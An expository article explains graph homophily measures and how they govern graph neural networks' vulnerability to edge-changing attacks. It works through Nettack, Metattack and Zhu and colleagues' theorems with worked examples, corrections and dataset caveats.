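# Graph homophily and the robustness of graph neural networks to structural attacks

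## Graph neural networks, label similarity and structural attacks

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of nodes joined in pairs by edges. In a citation graph, for example, the nodes are scientific papers and the edges are citations. To classify a node, a GNN combines the node's own features, such as the words in a paper, with the features of its neighbours. This works well when neighbours tend to belong to the same class, which is called homophily. Using neighbours' features also makes the model vulnerable, because someone who cannot change a paper's words may still be able to change how the model classifies it by adding a few false citations around it.

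Researchers studied homophily and vulnerability separately for some years. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2022) gave what they believe to be the first formal analysis of the relation between the two in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* Understanding their analysis requires some background on how the models compute, how to measure the similarity of neighbours, and what an attacker can do.

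### Averaging over neighbours

The usual task is semi-supervised node classification. The model receives the whole graph, the features of every node and the class labels of only a few nodes, and it has to infer the missing labels. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained on 20 labelled nodes per class. On Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers in seven classes, that is 140 papers, or about 5% of the total.

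Their model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), is still the standard reference point. One layer computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2}H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right).$$

$H^{(l)}$ has one row of numbers per node, and in the first layer these are the node's features. The matrix $\tilde{A}$ has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge, and 1s along the diagonal so that each node counts as its own neighbour. Multiplying by $\tilde{A}$ sums the rows in each node's neighbourhood, and the $\tilde{D}$ factors, built from the node degrees (how many neighbours each node has), scale that sum to something close to an average. The layer then multiplies the result by $W^{(l)}$, a matrix of weights learned from the labelled nodes, and applies $\sigma$, a nonlinear function that typically replaces negative numbers with zero.

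A small example shows both steps. Papers 1, 2 and 3 belong to class A, papers 4 and 5 belong to class B, and the citations are 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5. Each paper's two features are the shares of its technical vocabulary that come from topic A and topic B, which add up to 1. For simplicity, the example uses a plain average and assumes that training has produced a map whose score for A is the averaged A-share minus the averaged B-share, and whose score for B is the negative of that.

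| Paper | Class | Own A-share | Papers averaged | Averaged A-share | Score for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.0 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| 2 | A | 0.8 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| 3 | A | 0.4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 4 | B | 0.2 | 3, 4, 5 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 5 | B | 0.0 | 4, 5 | 0.10 | −0.80 |

Paper 3's own vocabulary leans towards B, so a classifier that ignored citations would get it wrong. Its neighbours raise the average to 0.60, and the model classifies it correctly. Adding one false citation between papers 3 and 5 lowers the average to (0.4 + 1.0 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.0)/5 = 0.48. The score for A drops to −0.04, and the model assigns paper 3 to class B. Kipf and Welling's exact weighting, which also takes the neighbours' degrees into account, gives the same reversal.

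A GCN usually has two such layers, so a prediction also depends on nodes two steps away. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reported an accuracy of 0.80 for a two-layer GCN, compared with 0.56 for an ordinary two-layer network that uses only each node's own features. This gain comes from the edges, which a structural attack changes.

### Measuring how alike neighbours are

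The homophily ratio, h, is the fraction of a graph's edges that join two nodes of the same class. In the example, four of the five edges do, so h = 0.8. The false citation lowers h to 4/6, or 0.67.

Taken alone, h is hard to interpret, because some edges will join like nodes by luck. If edges ignored the classes entirely, and the |Y| classes were balanced, the two ends of an edge would match with probability 1/|Y|. Adjusted homophily, λ, corrects for this:

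$$\lambda = \frac{h|Y| - 1}{|Y| - 1}.$$

λ = 1 means that every edge joins like nodes, and λ = 0 means that edges join like nodes only as often as chance would produce. If a graph has h = 0.53 and two classes, the chance level is 0.50 and λ is 0.06, so edges join like nodes barely more often than chance. With the same h and seven classes, the chance level is 0.14 and λ is 0.45, so edges join like nodes nearly four times as often as chance. A homophilous graph has h well above its chance level, and a heterophilous graph has h well below it.

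When classes are unbalanced the chance level moves. Platonov, Babenko and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification*, recommend the general form

$$\lambda = \frac{h - \sum_k \bar{p}_k^2}{1 - \sum_k \bar{p}_k^2},$$

where $\bar{p}_k$ is the share of all edge ends that fall on class k. The five papers have ten edge ends, seven in class A and three in class B. Chance agreement is therefore 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, and λ is 0.22/0.42, or 0.52, where the balanced formula would have given 0.60. Sometimes the correction changes the whole picture. Platonov and colleagues report a two-class graph called Questions with h = 0.84, which looks strongly homophilous, and λ = 0.02. One class there is so dominant that most edges would join like nodes whatever the wiring.

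With balanced classes, the lowest possible λ is −1/(|Y| − 1), which is −1 for two classes but only −0.25 for five. When there are many classes, a slightly negative λ can therefore mean fairly strong heterophily.

Both h and λ describe a whole graph, but a single node's neighbourhood can be quite different. Paper 1 has only class-A neighbours, so its local homophily is 1. Paper 3 has two same-class neighbours out of three (0.67), and paper 4 has one out of two (0.50). Some authors report the average of these local values, usually called node homophily, instead of h; for the five papers it is 0.83. An attack on a single node can change its local homophily substantially while barely changing h. The false citation lowers paper 3's local value from 0.67 to 0.50, whereas in the version of Cora that Zhu and colleagues used, with 5,069 edges, one extra edge changes h by less than 0.0002.

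Edges can be useful to a model even when homophily is low. If papers in class A cited only papers in class B, and vice versa, h would be 0, but a neighbour's label would reveal a node's own label exactly. Platonov and colleagues measure this with label informativeness, the fraction of the uncertainty about a node's label that a neighbour's label removes. On their synthetic graphs, the accuracy of GraphSAGE, a GNN that processes a node's own features separately from its neighbours' average, had a rank correlation of 0.93 with label informativeness and only 0.05 with λ. However, most real graphs with low homophily also have label informativeness close to zero. *Beyond Fixed Features* (2026) therefore uses λ only to describe a graph's structure and draws no conclusions from it about how reliable the neighbours are.

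Feature similarity is how alike the inputs of two nodes are, regardless of their labels. Papers 3 and 4 have similar vocabularies (A-shares of 0.4 and 0.2) but different classes, whereas papers 1 and 3 share a class but have very different vocabularies. Feature similarity and label similarity often go together in real data, but they don't have to, and Platonov and colleagues point out that a graph can be heterophilous in its labels and homophilous in its features. This matters for defending a model because most labels are unknown, so a defence that looks for suspicious edges generally has to judge them by features.

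### What an attacker can do

In a structural attack, an attacker adds or removes edges, without changing the features, to make a GNN misclassify nodes. The attack is targeted if the attacker wants one chosen node, the target node, to be misclassified, and untargeted if the attacker wants to lower accuracy across the graph. Zhu and colleagues use the term "gambit node" for the node whose connection the attacker changes to reach the target. In the example, paper 3 is the target and paper 5 is the gambit. The attacker can change the target's own edges, which is called a direct attack, or change edges elsewhere and rely on the GNN's layers of averaging to carry the effect to the target, which is called an influencer attack.

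Attacks also differ in when they change the graph. An evasion attack changes it after training, so the model's weights stay fixed. A poisoning attack changes it before training, so the model learns its weights from corrupted data. Poisoning is harder to compute because the attacker has to anticipate what the model will learn. It is arguably also the more natural threat for node classification, where the nodes to be classified are already in the graph during training and any change to the graph may lead to retraining.

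The attacker works within a budget, a limit on the number of edge changes. Budgets vary enough between experiments that raw success rates are hard to compare. Zhu and colleagues allowed one change per target when they tested their theory. When they compared models, they allowed as many changes as the target had neighbours. This is a large budget, because it lets the attacker give a node as many false neighbours as it had true ones. For untargeted attacks, they allowed changes equal to 20% of the number of edges, or about 1,000 changes on Cora.

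The attacker usually does not have access to the victim model. The common assumption is that the attacker knows the graph, the features and the training labels, and uses them to train a substitute, called a surrogate model. The attacker then uses the surrogate to compute the changes to the graph and hopes they transfer to the victim model.

The attacker tries to reduce the margin, which is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. Paper 3 starts with a margin of 0.20 − (−0.20) = 0.40. After the false citation, its margin is −0.04 − 0.04 = −0.08, and a negative margin means the paper is misclassified. The attack loss is the margin with its sign reversed, so it rises from −0.40 to 0.08. Zhu and colleagues state their theorems in terms of this loss and count an attack as effective if it raises the loss.

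Two early attacks appear in many experiments. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) still includes the older one, Nettack.

Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) introduced the targeted attack Nettack in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*. It searches for the graph that maximises the gap in log-probability between the best wrong class and the target's original class. Solving this exactly would mean retraining a model for every candidate graph, so Nettack trains a surrogate once, a two-layer GCN without the nonlinear step, which amounts to two rounds of averaging and one learned map. It then scores the available edge changes by their effect on the target under this surrogate, makes the best one, and repeats until the budget runs out. To keep the changes inconspicuous, it uses a statistical test to reject those that would noticeably distort the graph's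 degree distribution. Nettack can also alter features, but structural attacks don't use this option.

*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) proposed Metattack, an untargeted poisoning attack. The attacker wants high error after training, but training itself depends on the graph. Metattack therefore treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter and differentiates through the training of a surrogate model to get the meta-gradient, which estimates how each entry affects the final loss. For unconnected nodes, the meta-gradient estimates the effect of adding an edge, and for connected nodes, Metattack flips the sign to estimate the effect of removing one. It changes the highest-scoring pair, recomputes the meta-gradient, and repeats until it has used its budget of edge changes. Changing one edge at a time is a compromise, because Cora alone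 has about three million node pairs, too many to search every combination. The attacker also lacks the test labels, so one variant uses the surrogate's predictions in their place. Zügner and Günnemann found that GCNs trained on the resulting graphs could do worse than a simple baseline that ignores edges.

### The graphs that recur

Most of the evidence comes from a small set of public graphs. Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed are citation networks. FB100 is a Facebook social network, and Snap Patents is a network of patents. In Actor, an edge joins two actors who appear on the same Wikipedia page. Chameleon and Squirrel consist of linked Wikipedia articles, grouped into five classes by monthly traffic.

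| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Chance level | h | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,485 | 5,069 | 7 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 3,668 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,324 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| FB100 | 2,032 | 78,733 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Snap Patents (sample) | 4,562 | 12,103 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.13 | −0.08 |
| Actor | 7,600 | 26,659 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
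| Chameleon | 2,277 | 36,101 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.25 (node average) | about 0.06 |
| Squirrel | 5,201 | 217,073 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.22 (node average) | about 0.02 |

The first five rows follow Zhu and colleagues, who use smaller versions of Cora and Citeseer than Kipf and Welling do. The Actor row comes from Platonov and colleagues, and the last two rows come from *Is Heterophily A Real Nightmare For Graph Neural Networks* (2021). Except for Actor, the λ values are approximations from applying the balanced formula to the published ratios. For Cora, the result agrees with the 0.77 that Platonov and colleagues computed on the full graph.

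The table gives node averages for Chameleon and Squirrel because their edge-based figures look unreliable. *Is Heterophily A Real Nightmare For Graph Neural Networks*, the source of those figures, reports an h of 0.375 for Actor, while Platonov and colleagues report 0.22. It also counts 6,885 more edges than they do. Platonov and colleagues removed self-loops, which are edges that join a node to itself and so always count as "same class". Self-loops probably explain the difference, since adding 6,885 of them would raise h from 0.22 to about 0.38. The edge-based values for Chameleon (0.28) and Squirrel (0.24) may be too high for the same reason.

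By the definition above, only the Snap Patents sample is clearly heterophilous among the last five graphs in the table, though papers routinely call all five heterophilous. The other four are close to chance, which Zhu and colleagues call weakly heterophilous. The full Snap Patents graph has almost three million nodes, an h of 0.22 and a λ of 0.00. Zhu and colleagues used a subsample that kept 20% of the neighbours of each node they visited, and the sampling itself seems to have pushed h below chance. There is therefore less evidence about truly heterophilous graphs than the number of datasets suggests. The graphs also differ greatly in density, with an average degree of about 77 in FB100 and 3 to 6 in the citation networks and the patent sample.

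### Duplicate nodes in Chameleon and Squirrel

More seriously, many nodes in Chameleon and Squirrel appear to be duplicates. In *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily*, Platonov, Diskin and colleagues (2023) found large groups of nodes with exactly the same neighbours and monthly traffic. In Squirrel, 48 nodes share the same 15 neighbours and a traffic figure of 370,193. Nodes could have the same neighbours by coincidence, but they are unlikely to also have identical traffic when the figures run to 850,000. The researchers counted 2,978 duplicates among Squirrel's 5,201 nodes and 1,387 among Chameleon's 2,277.

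Duplicates share a label because the classes derive from traffic, and copies of the same node appear in both the training and test sets. A model can then label a test node by matching its neighbourhood to that of a training node. GraphSAGE correctly classified 75% of Chameleon's duplicates and 46% of its other nodes; on Squirrel the figures were 52% and 35%.

Removing the duplicates leaves 890 nodes in Chameleon and 2,223 in Squirrel, and it changes how the models rank. FSGNN, a model for heterophilous graphs that came first on both original datasets, fell from 69% to 36% on Squirrel, where it ranked tenth of 17, and from 78% to 41% on Chameleon, where it ranked fourth. The plain GCN lost nine points on Chameleon and none on Squirrel. Rankings on the original graphs therefore depend a good deal on how well each model exploits the leak. The original graphs are still used, however. *Efficient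 Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation* (2026) acknowledges the duplicates but presents its main results on the original versions because those are standard, and gives the filtered results in an appendix.

The leak probably also affects measurements of robustness, though Platonov and colleagues did not test this. A model that recognises a duplicate by its exact set of neighbours may no longer be able to do so after an attacker changes an edge or two, so part of any measured drop in accuracy could come from losing the leaked information. The filtered graphs avoid this problem, but their edges add little accuracy for an attack to remove. A network that ignores edges reached about 37% on both graphs, against 39% for the GCN on Squirrel and 41% on Chameleon. An attack that lowers the GCN's accuracy by more than three or four points therefore makes it worse than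 a model without any edges.

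## Why effective attacks lower homophily when neighbours are alike

A GNN trained on a homophilous graph learns to treat the features of a node's neighbours as evidence about the node's class. Adding an edge to a node of another class supplies misleading evidence, and deleting an edge to a node of the same class removes good evidence. Both changes lower h. Experimenters had noticed that attacks tend to make these changes, and Zhu and colleagues proved in their Theorem 1 that, for a simplified network on a homophilous graph, no other change to a single edge can raise the attack loss. The proof also gives the size of the effect, although one of its assumptions distorts that size a good deal.

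### The simplified network

In the simplified setting, all nodes of a class have the same features. Node v has the feature vector

$$x_v = p\cdot\text{onehot}(y_v) + \frac{1-p}{|Y|}\cdot\mathbf{1},$$

where onehot(y_v) is a list of |Y| numbers with a 1 in the position of v's class and 0 elsewhere, and **1** is a list of ones. The parameter p sets how strongly the features indicate the class. With seven classes and p = 0.5, the entry for a node's own class is 0.57 and each of the other six is 0.07.

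For every node, a fraction h of its neighbours belong to its own class and the rest are spread evenly over the other classes. The target, the training nodes and all their direct neighbours have the same degree, d. The training set contains at least one node of each class.

The network averages twice and then applies one learned map, W, with no nonlinear step:

$$Z = \bar{A}_s^2 X W.$$

$\bar{A}_s$ replaces each node's row with the plain average of its own row and its neighbours' rows, so for a node with d neighbours, each row has weight 1/(d + 1). Nettack's surrogate is also linear, but Zügner and colleagues keep Kipf and Welling's weighting by the degrees of both nodes.

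It helps to split the features into a constant, which adds the same amount to every class's score, and a class signal, $e_y = \text{onehot}(y) - \mathbf{1}/|Y|$. The class signals of all |Y| classes sum to zero. The average signal among the neighbours of a node of class y is therefore

$$h\,e_y + \frac{1-h}{|Y|-1}\sum_{k\neq y} e_k = \left(h - \frac{1-h}{|Y|-1}\right)e_y = \lambda e_y.$$

So adjusted homophily, which the previous section introduced as a correction for chance, is also the fraction of the class signal that remains after averaging over a node's neighbours. The node itself contributes its full signal. One round of averaging thus leaves a fraction

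$$r = \frac{1 + d\lambda}{d+1},$$

and two rounds leave r².

Training on the clean graph then only has to undo this shrinkage. The best W multiplies the signal by 1/(p r²), which gives the true class a score of 1 and every other class a score of 0. Before the attack, every node therefore has a margin of 1 and an attack loss of −1. The matrix printed in the proof omits a constant that would add 1/|Y| to every score, but this doesn't change the margins. The parameter p cancels, so the strength of the features doesn't affect the result.

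That cancellation points to a limitation of the model, which can describe how edges do harm but not why they are used. Averaging over neighbours normally helps by reducing the effect of atypical features. In this model, all nodes of a class have the same features, so a classifier that ignored the edges would also be perfect.

### One changed edge

Suppose an attacker adds an edge between the target v and a gambit node u, which has degree d_a before the change. This is an evasion attack, so W stays fixed. Zhu and colleagues also hold the existing averaging weights fixed and give the new edge a weight of 1/(d_a + 1).

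The gambit's class signal now reaches the target by two routes. In the second round of averaging, the target receives what the gambit computed in the first round, its averaged message, which carries a fraction (1 + d_aλ)/(d_a + 1) of the class signal. The target also received the gambit's raw features in the first round, and in the second it passes them on to itself through its self-loop, with weight 1/(d + 1). Adding the two contributions, applying the weight of the new edge and undoing the shrinkage as W does gives

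$$c = \frac{1}{(d_a+1)\,r^2}\left[\frac{1+d_a\lambda}{d_a+1} + \frac{1}{d+1}\right].$$

If the gambit belongs to another class, c goes to the score of that class and the loss rises by c. If the gambit belongs to the target's own class, c goes to the true class and the loss falls by c. Zhu and colleagues write the same quantity without λ, in their equations 3 and 5:

$$c = \frac{(d+1)(|Y|-1)\,S}{(d_a+1)^2\,\big(d(h|Y|-1)+|Y|-1\big)^2},$$

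$$S = d_a\big(d(h|Y|-1)+h|Y|+|Y|-2\big)+(d+2)(|Y|-1).$$

Theorem 1 assumes h ≥ 1/|Y|, which is equivalent to λ ≥ 0. In that range the averaged message and the raw features both contribute a positive amount to c, so c is positive. Adding an edge to a node in another class then raises the loss, while adding one to a node in the same class lowers it. Removing an edge has the opposite effect, so removing a same-class edge raises the loss.

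In the paper's equations, the loss also falls by c when the attacker removes an edge to another class. This is exact for two classes. With three or more, the removal lowers the score of one wrong class, but the remaining wrong classes stay at 0 and determine the margin, so the loss does not change. The theorem requires only that the loss does not rise, which holds in both cases.

At the chance level, where λ = 0, c is still well above zero. It can change sign only when λ is negative, and whether it does depends on the degrees of the two nodes.

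The theorem also requires the gambit to be correctly classified. The network uses the features of the gambit and its neighbours, without access to the gambit's label. If the network misclassified a node of another class as a member of the target's class, an edge to that node would support the correct prediction for the target.

### A worked example

A graph with seven classes, h = 0.8 and d = 4 is close to Cora. These values describe an average node, since no single node can have 3.2 neighbours of its own class. They give λ = 4.6/6 = 0.767, r = (1 + 4 × 0.767)/5 = 0.813 and r² = 0.662.

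For a gambit node of another class with three neighbours, the averaged message carries 3.3/4 = 0.825 of the class signal and the raw features add 1/5 = 0.2, for a total of 1.025. Multiplying by the edge weight of 1/4 gives 0.256, and dividing by r² gives c = 0.39, so one false edge lowers the target's margin from 1 to 0.61.

For a gambit with a single neighbour, the sum is 0.883 + 0.2 = 1.083, the edge weight is 1/2, and c = 0.82. The edge weight accounts for nearly all of the difference.

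Neither edge alone causes a misclassification, which requires the loss to rise by more than 1. With the averaging weights fixed, the effects of several false edges add up if they all support the same wrong class. Three edges to gambits of degree 3 in one class raise the loss by 1.16 and flip the prediction. Three edges to three different classes leave the margin at 0.61, because each raises the score of a different wrong class. In this model, an attacker should therefore connect all the false edges to one wrong class.

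### Direct and indirect changes

The second part of Theorem 1 concerns influencer attacks, which leave the target's own edges alone. According to the theorem, such a change always raises the loss by less than a direct one. The formula for the indirect change, equation 8 in the proof, is

$$c_{\text{indirect}} = \frac{1}{(d_a+1)\,r^2}\cdot\frac{1+d_a\lambda}{d_a+1}$$

when written in terms of λ. This is the direct formula without the gambit's raw features, since the target no longer has the gambit as a neighbour in the first round. In the example with d_a = 3 it gives 0.31, compared with 0.39 for the direct change.

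Equation 8 seems to overstate the effect of indirect attacks. The gap of one fifth would make them a good substitute for direct attacks. Suppose the attacker connects one of the target's neighbours to the gambit. In two rounds of averaging, the gambit's raw features can reach that neighbour and then the target, but the gambit's averaged message would need a third round. The neighbour's contribution also has a weight of only 1/(d + 1) in the target's average. Tracing the edge through the network with the same fixed weights gives a rise of 0.08 instead of 0.31. The theorem's ranking of direct over indirect changes therefore holds by a wider margin than the proof suggests.

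### Recomputing the averages

The proof's weakest assumption is that the averaging weights are fixed. In a network that takes plain averages, a target with d neighbours gives itself and each neighbour a weight of 1/(d + 1), which becomes 1/(d + 2) after an edge is added. The gambit's degree does not affect this weight, yet the proof uses 1/(d_a + 1). That value is right for removals, because the target's existing neighbours all have degree d, but it is right for additions only by coincidence. In a GCN with Kipf and Welling's weighting, an edge's weight does fall as the gambit's degree rises, but only with the square root of that degree.

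It is not hard to do the calculation again with every average recomputed after the change. Adding an edge gives the target a signal for its own class of

$$a = \frac{1}{d+2}\left[\frac{1+d\lambda}{d+2} + d\lambda r + \frac{1}{d_a+2}\right]$$

and a signal for the gambit's class of

$$b = \frac{1}{d+2}\left[\frac{1}{d+2} + \frac{1+d_a\lambda}{d_a+2}\right].$$

The margin is (a − b)/r² if the classes differ and (a + b)/r² if they are the same. The last term of a, 1/(d_a + 2), arises because edges are undirected, so the gambit now averages in the target's features and passes some of them back.

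The table compares the two calculations for the example above, with seven classes, h = 0.8 and d = 4.

| Change at the target | Change in loss, averaging weights fixed | Change in loss, averages recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Add an edge to another class, gambit degree 1 | +0.82 | +0.31 |
| Add an edge to another class, gambit degree 3 | +0.39 | +0.36 |
| Remove an edge within the class | +0.31 | +0.08 |
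| Add an edge within the class, gambit degree 3 | −0.39 | −0.06 |
| Remove an edge to another class | 0 | −0.33 |

The signs agree with the theorem, but the sizes change considerably. The gambit with one neighbour loses its large advantage and is now slightly less harmful than the gambit with three, because the target's own features make up a third of the message it sends back. At least for plain averages, then, the formula gives low-degree gambits much larger effects because of the assumed edge weight.

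When the averages are recomputed after the change, removing a same-class edge does only about a fifth as much damage as adding a false one, because the remaining same-class neighbours take over the lost neighbour's share of the average. This gives an attacker a strong reason to prefer additions. The theorem doesn't capture that reason because it keeps the weights fixed, which makes the two kinds of change appear equally powerful for gambits of equal degree.

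Each additional false edge also has less effect than the one before it once the averages adjust. Flipping the example target with gambits of degree 3 takes six false edges instead of three.

Recomputing the averages can even reverse a sign. Take a target with a single neighbour in a barely homophilous graph, with d = 1 and λ = 0.1. Then r = 0.55, and the target's class signal is r² = 0.3025. Now add an edge to a node of the same class with a very high degree. The signal becomes

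$$\frac{1}{3}\left[\frac{1.1}{3} + 0.055 + \frac{1}{3} + 0.1\right] = 0.285.$$

The new edge raises h but lowers the margin from 1 to 0.94. The target's own features were its best evidence, and the edge cuts their weight in each round of averaging from a half to a third. It also adds a message that carries only a tenth of the class signal. Theorem 1 rules out a fall in the margin from an edge that raises h, and no such fall could happen if the averaging weights were fixed.

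However, the exception is narrow. With these values, it requires a gambit with at least 33 neighbours, and in general it requires a target with one neighbour and λ below 1/3. For a target with two or more neighbours and any λ from 0 to 1, an edge to a node of the same class never reduces the class signal. (In the worst case, where the gambit has unlimited degree, the change in the signal is a concave function of λ that is positive at λ = 0 and zero at λ = 1, so it cannot be negative in between.) The other three kinds of change also keep the direction given by the theorem. Even where the exception applies, same-class edges cannot cause a misclassification on their own, because everything they add to the average still favours the right class.

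So Theorem 1 is right about direction for nearly all targets, but its magnitudes are much less reliable, especially where they depend on the gambit's degree.

### Cross-class edges that do no harm

Effective attacks on a homophilous graph lower h, but not every change that lowers h is an effective attack. Zhu and colleagues make this point and cite *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (Ma, Shah and colleagues, 2021), which showed that a GCN can do very well on a graph where most edges join different classes.

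Their simplest example is the case from the previous section, where two classes link only to each other. If one class has the feature 0 and the other has the feature 1, averaging over neighbours swaps the two values, and a classifier trained on the averaged features will learn to match each class to its new value.

This example depends on all nodes of a class having the same kind of neighbourhood, and on that kind differing between classes. Ma and colleagues prove a more general version for random features. If the distribution of a node's neighbours' classes depends only on the node's own class, then all nodes of that class have the same expected representation after one round of averaging. Individual representations vary around this expectation, but the bound on the probability of a large deviation shrinks exponentially as the node's degree grows.

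They also work out when averaging helps. Suppose that there are two classes, that the features have normally distributed noise, and that edges occur with probability p within a class and q between classes. A linear classifier then makes fewer errors on a node's averaged features than on its own features if

$$\text{degree} > \left(\frac{p+q}{p-q}\right)^2.$$

For two balanced classes, (p − q)/(p + q) is λ, so the condition holds when a node's degree is above 1/λ². Because λ is squared, its sign doesn't matter. The threshold is 1.56 at both h = 0.9 and h = 0.1 (Ma and colleagues give 1.23, apparently an error), so two neighbours are enough. At h = 0.55 or 0.45, a node needs more than 100 neighbours. For a model that can learn the pattern, the difficult graphs are therefore those with h near 0.5.

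With more than two classes, h is no longer enough to tell useful cross-class edges from useless ones. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Heterophily for Graph Neural Networks*, extended the analysis to any number of classes. In large graphs that are not too sparse, one round of averaging multiplies the ratio of signal to noise between two classes by about

$$F = \sqrt{\frac{D}{2}}\;\lVert m_1 - m_2\rVert,$$

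where D is the average degree and m₁ and m₂ list the proportions of each class among the neighbours of the two classes. Averaging helps if F is above 1.

Suppose seven classes are arranged in a circle and each node has neighbours only from the two classes next to its own. No edge joins nodes of the same class, so h = 0. For the two classes that are hardest to tell apart, F = √D/2, and averaging helps when nodes have more than 4 neighbours. If the neighbours instead come evenly from all six other classes, h is still 0, but F = √D/6, and averaging helps only when nodes have more than 36 neighbours.

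Ma and colleagues tested this circular pattern on Cora. They added increasing numbers of edges between adjacent classes to the real graph (h = 0.81) and trained a GCN on each version. Accuracy first fell and then rose. It reached 86% at h = 0.25, higher than on the original graph, and approached 100% as they added more edges. When they connected a larger share of the new edges to random other classes, accuracy at h = 0.25 was lower, and with enough randomness, accuracy kept falling as edges were added. The paper also reports that on Chameleon and Squirrel, a well-tuned GCN beats several models designed for heterophily, but those graphs contain the duplicate nodes described earlier, so the Cora experiment is better evidence.

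The results are consistent with Theorem 1 because the GCN in these experiments learned its weights on the altered graph. In an evasion attack, the GCN keeps the weights it learned on the clean graph, so it still treats a neighbour's class as evidence of the node's own class, even if the new edges follow a regular pattern.

A model trained on a poisoned graph can adapt to the attack, but a typical attack gives it little consistent pattern to learn. A false edge at one target makes that node's neighbourhood different from those of the other nodes in its class. Wang and colleagues found that such inconsistency within a class makes classes harder to separate, much as a lower average degree would. Creating a consistent pattern would also take far more edges than attackers can usually add. Ma and colleagues had to add more than twice Cora's original number of edges to lower its h from 0.81 to 0.25.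 An attacker who added 20% more edges, all between classes, would lower h only to about 0.67. With so few additions, the original homophilous pattern still dominates, and Ma and colleagues note that cross-class edges act as noise whether they follow a pattern or are random.

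## How node degree decides the direction when neighbours are unlike

On a homophilous graph, a gambit node's own features and those of its neighbours indicate the same class. On a heterophilous graph they can indicate different classes, so an edge to the gambit can help or harm the target, depending on which features dominate. Zhu and colleagues analyse this case in Theorem 2, which uses the same simplified network as Theorem 1 but allows any h from 0 to 1. They find that whether the edge helps or harms the target depends on how many neighbours the target and the gambit have.

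### Theorem 2

Let the target have d neighbours and the gambit d_a neighbours before the change. Adding an edge to a node of another class or removing an edge to a node of the same class increases heterophily, and the opposite changes reduce it. For a single change to the target's own edges, there are three cases when the network classifies the gambit correctly.

- If d ≤ |Y| − 2, only changes that increase heterophily can raise the attack loss, whatever the values of d_a and h.
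- If d > |Y| − 2, the same holds as long as the gambit's degree is below

$$d_1 = \frac{(d+2)(|Y|-1)}{d-|Y|+2}.$$

- If d > |Y| − 2 and d_a ≥ d₁, the direction depends on h. Only changes that reduce heterophily raise the loss when h is below

$$h_1 = \frac{d_a(d-|Y|+2)-(d+2)(|Y|-1)}{(d+1)\,|Y|\,d_a}.$$

The theorem's last case omits values of h above h₁, but equation 4 of the proof covers them, and the direction for those values is the usual one. *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (2024), a survey, summarizes the result as showing that the change in homophily depends on node degrees, but leaves out how far below chance h has to be.

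The thresholds become simpler in terms of adjusted homophily. The condition h < h₁ is the same as

$$\lambda < -\frac{d+d_a+2}{d_a(d+1)},$$

which no longer contains the number of classes. That number matters only because it limits how negative λ can be. The lowest possible value is −1/(|Y| − 1), at h = 0, and if even this value is not below the bound, no reversal can happen. The conditions on d and d₁ express exactly that. With 20 classes, for instance, λ cannot fall below −0.053, and a target needs at least 19 neighbours before any gambit can reverse the direction.

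### Why a gambit can count against its own class

The effect of one edge, c, has the same sign as

$$\frac{1+d_a\lambda}{d_a+1}+\frac{1}{d+1}.$$

The left-hand term is the gambit's averaged message, and the right-hand term is its raw features.

The message averages the gambit's features with those of its d_a neighbours. When λ is negative, each neighbour on average weakens the message's support for the gambit's class. If the gambit has few neighbours, its own features dominate and the message still supports its class. Once it has more than 1/|λ| neighbours, their combined effect outweighs its own features, and the message becomes evidence against its class.

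The raw features always support the gambit's class, but their weight shrinks as the target gains neighbours, so the target's degree matters too. The sum can be negative only if both d_a and d + 1 are above 1/|λ|, and even that may not be enough.

Take five classes, h = 0.05 and a target with ten neighbours, which gives λ = −0.1875.

| Gambit's degree | Averaged message | Raw features | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
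| 3 | +0.109 | +0.091 | +0.200 |
| 11 | −0.089 | +0.091 | +0.002 |
| 12 | −0.096 | +0.091 | −0.005 |
| 20 | −0.131 | +0.091 | −0.040 |

The sign switches at degree 12. Here d₁ is 6.9, so a gambit with seven neighbours could reverse the direction, but only when h is below 0.003. The threshold h₁ rises to 0.055 for a gambit with 12 neighbours and 0.084 for one with 20. It never exceeds 0.127, however many neighbours the gambit has, so it stays below the chance level of 0.20.

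When the sum is negative, adding an edge to a well-connected node of the target's own class lowers the score of the true class. Removing an edge to a well-connected node of another class also helps the attacker, because that node was lowering the score of that other class. Adding an edge to a node of another class no longer helps. It lowers the loss when there are two classes, and leaves it unchanged when there are more because the other wrong classes still determine the margin.

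The proof also gives a reversal for indirect changes, where the gambit connects to one of the target's neighbours. The condition is d_a > 1/|λ|, because the formula contains only the averaged message. But as with Theorem 1, only the gambit's raw features can reach the target in two rounds, and they always support its class. So with the averaging weights held fixed, indirect changes should not reverse.

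### How many neighbours a reversal takes

If the target and the gambit have the same degree, D, the condition reduces to

$$D > \frac{2}{|\lambda|}.$$

This is the relevant condition for removals, because the model gives all the target's existing neighbours the same degree as the target. It also shows how quickly the requirement grows as a graph approaches the chance level.

| Classes | h | λ | Smallest equal degree that reverses the direction |
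|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.50 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | −0.10 | 21 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.25 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.05 | −0.19 | 11 |
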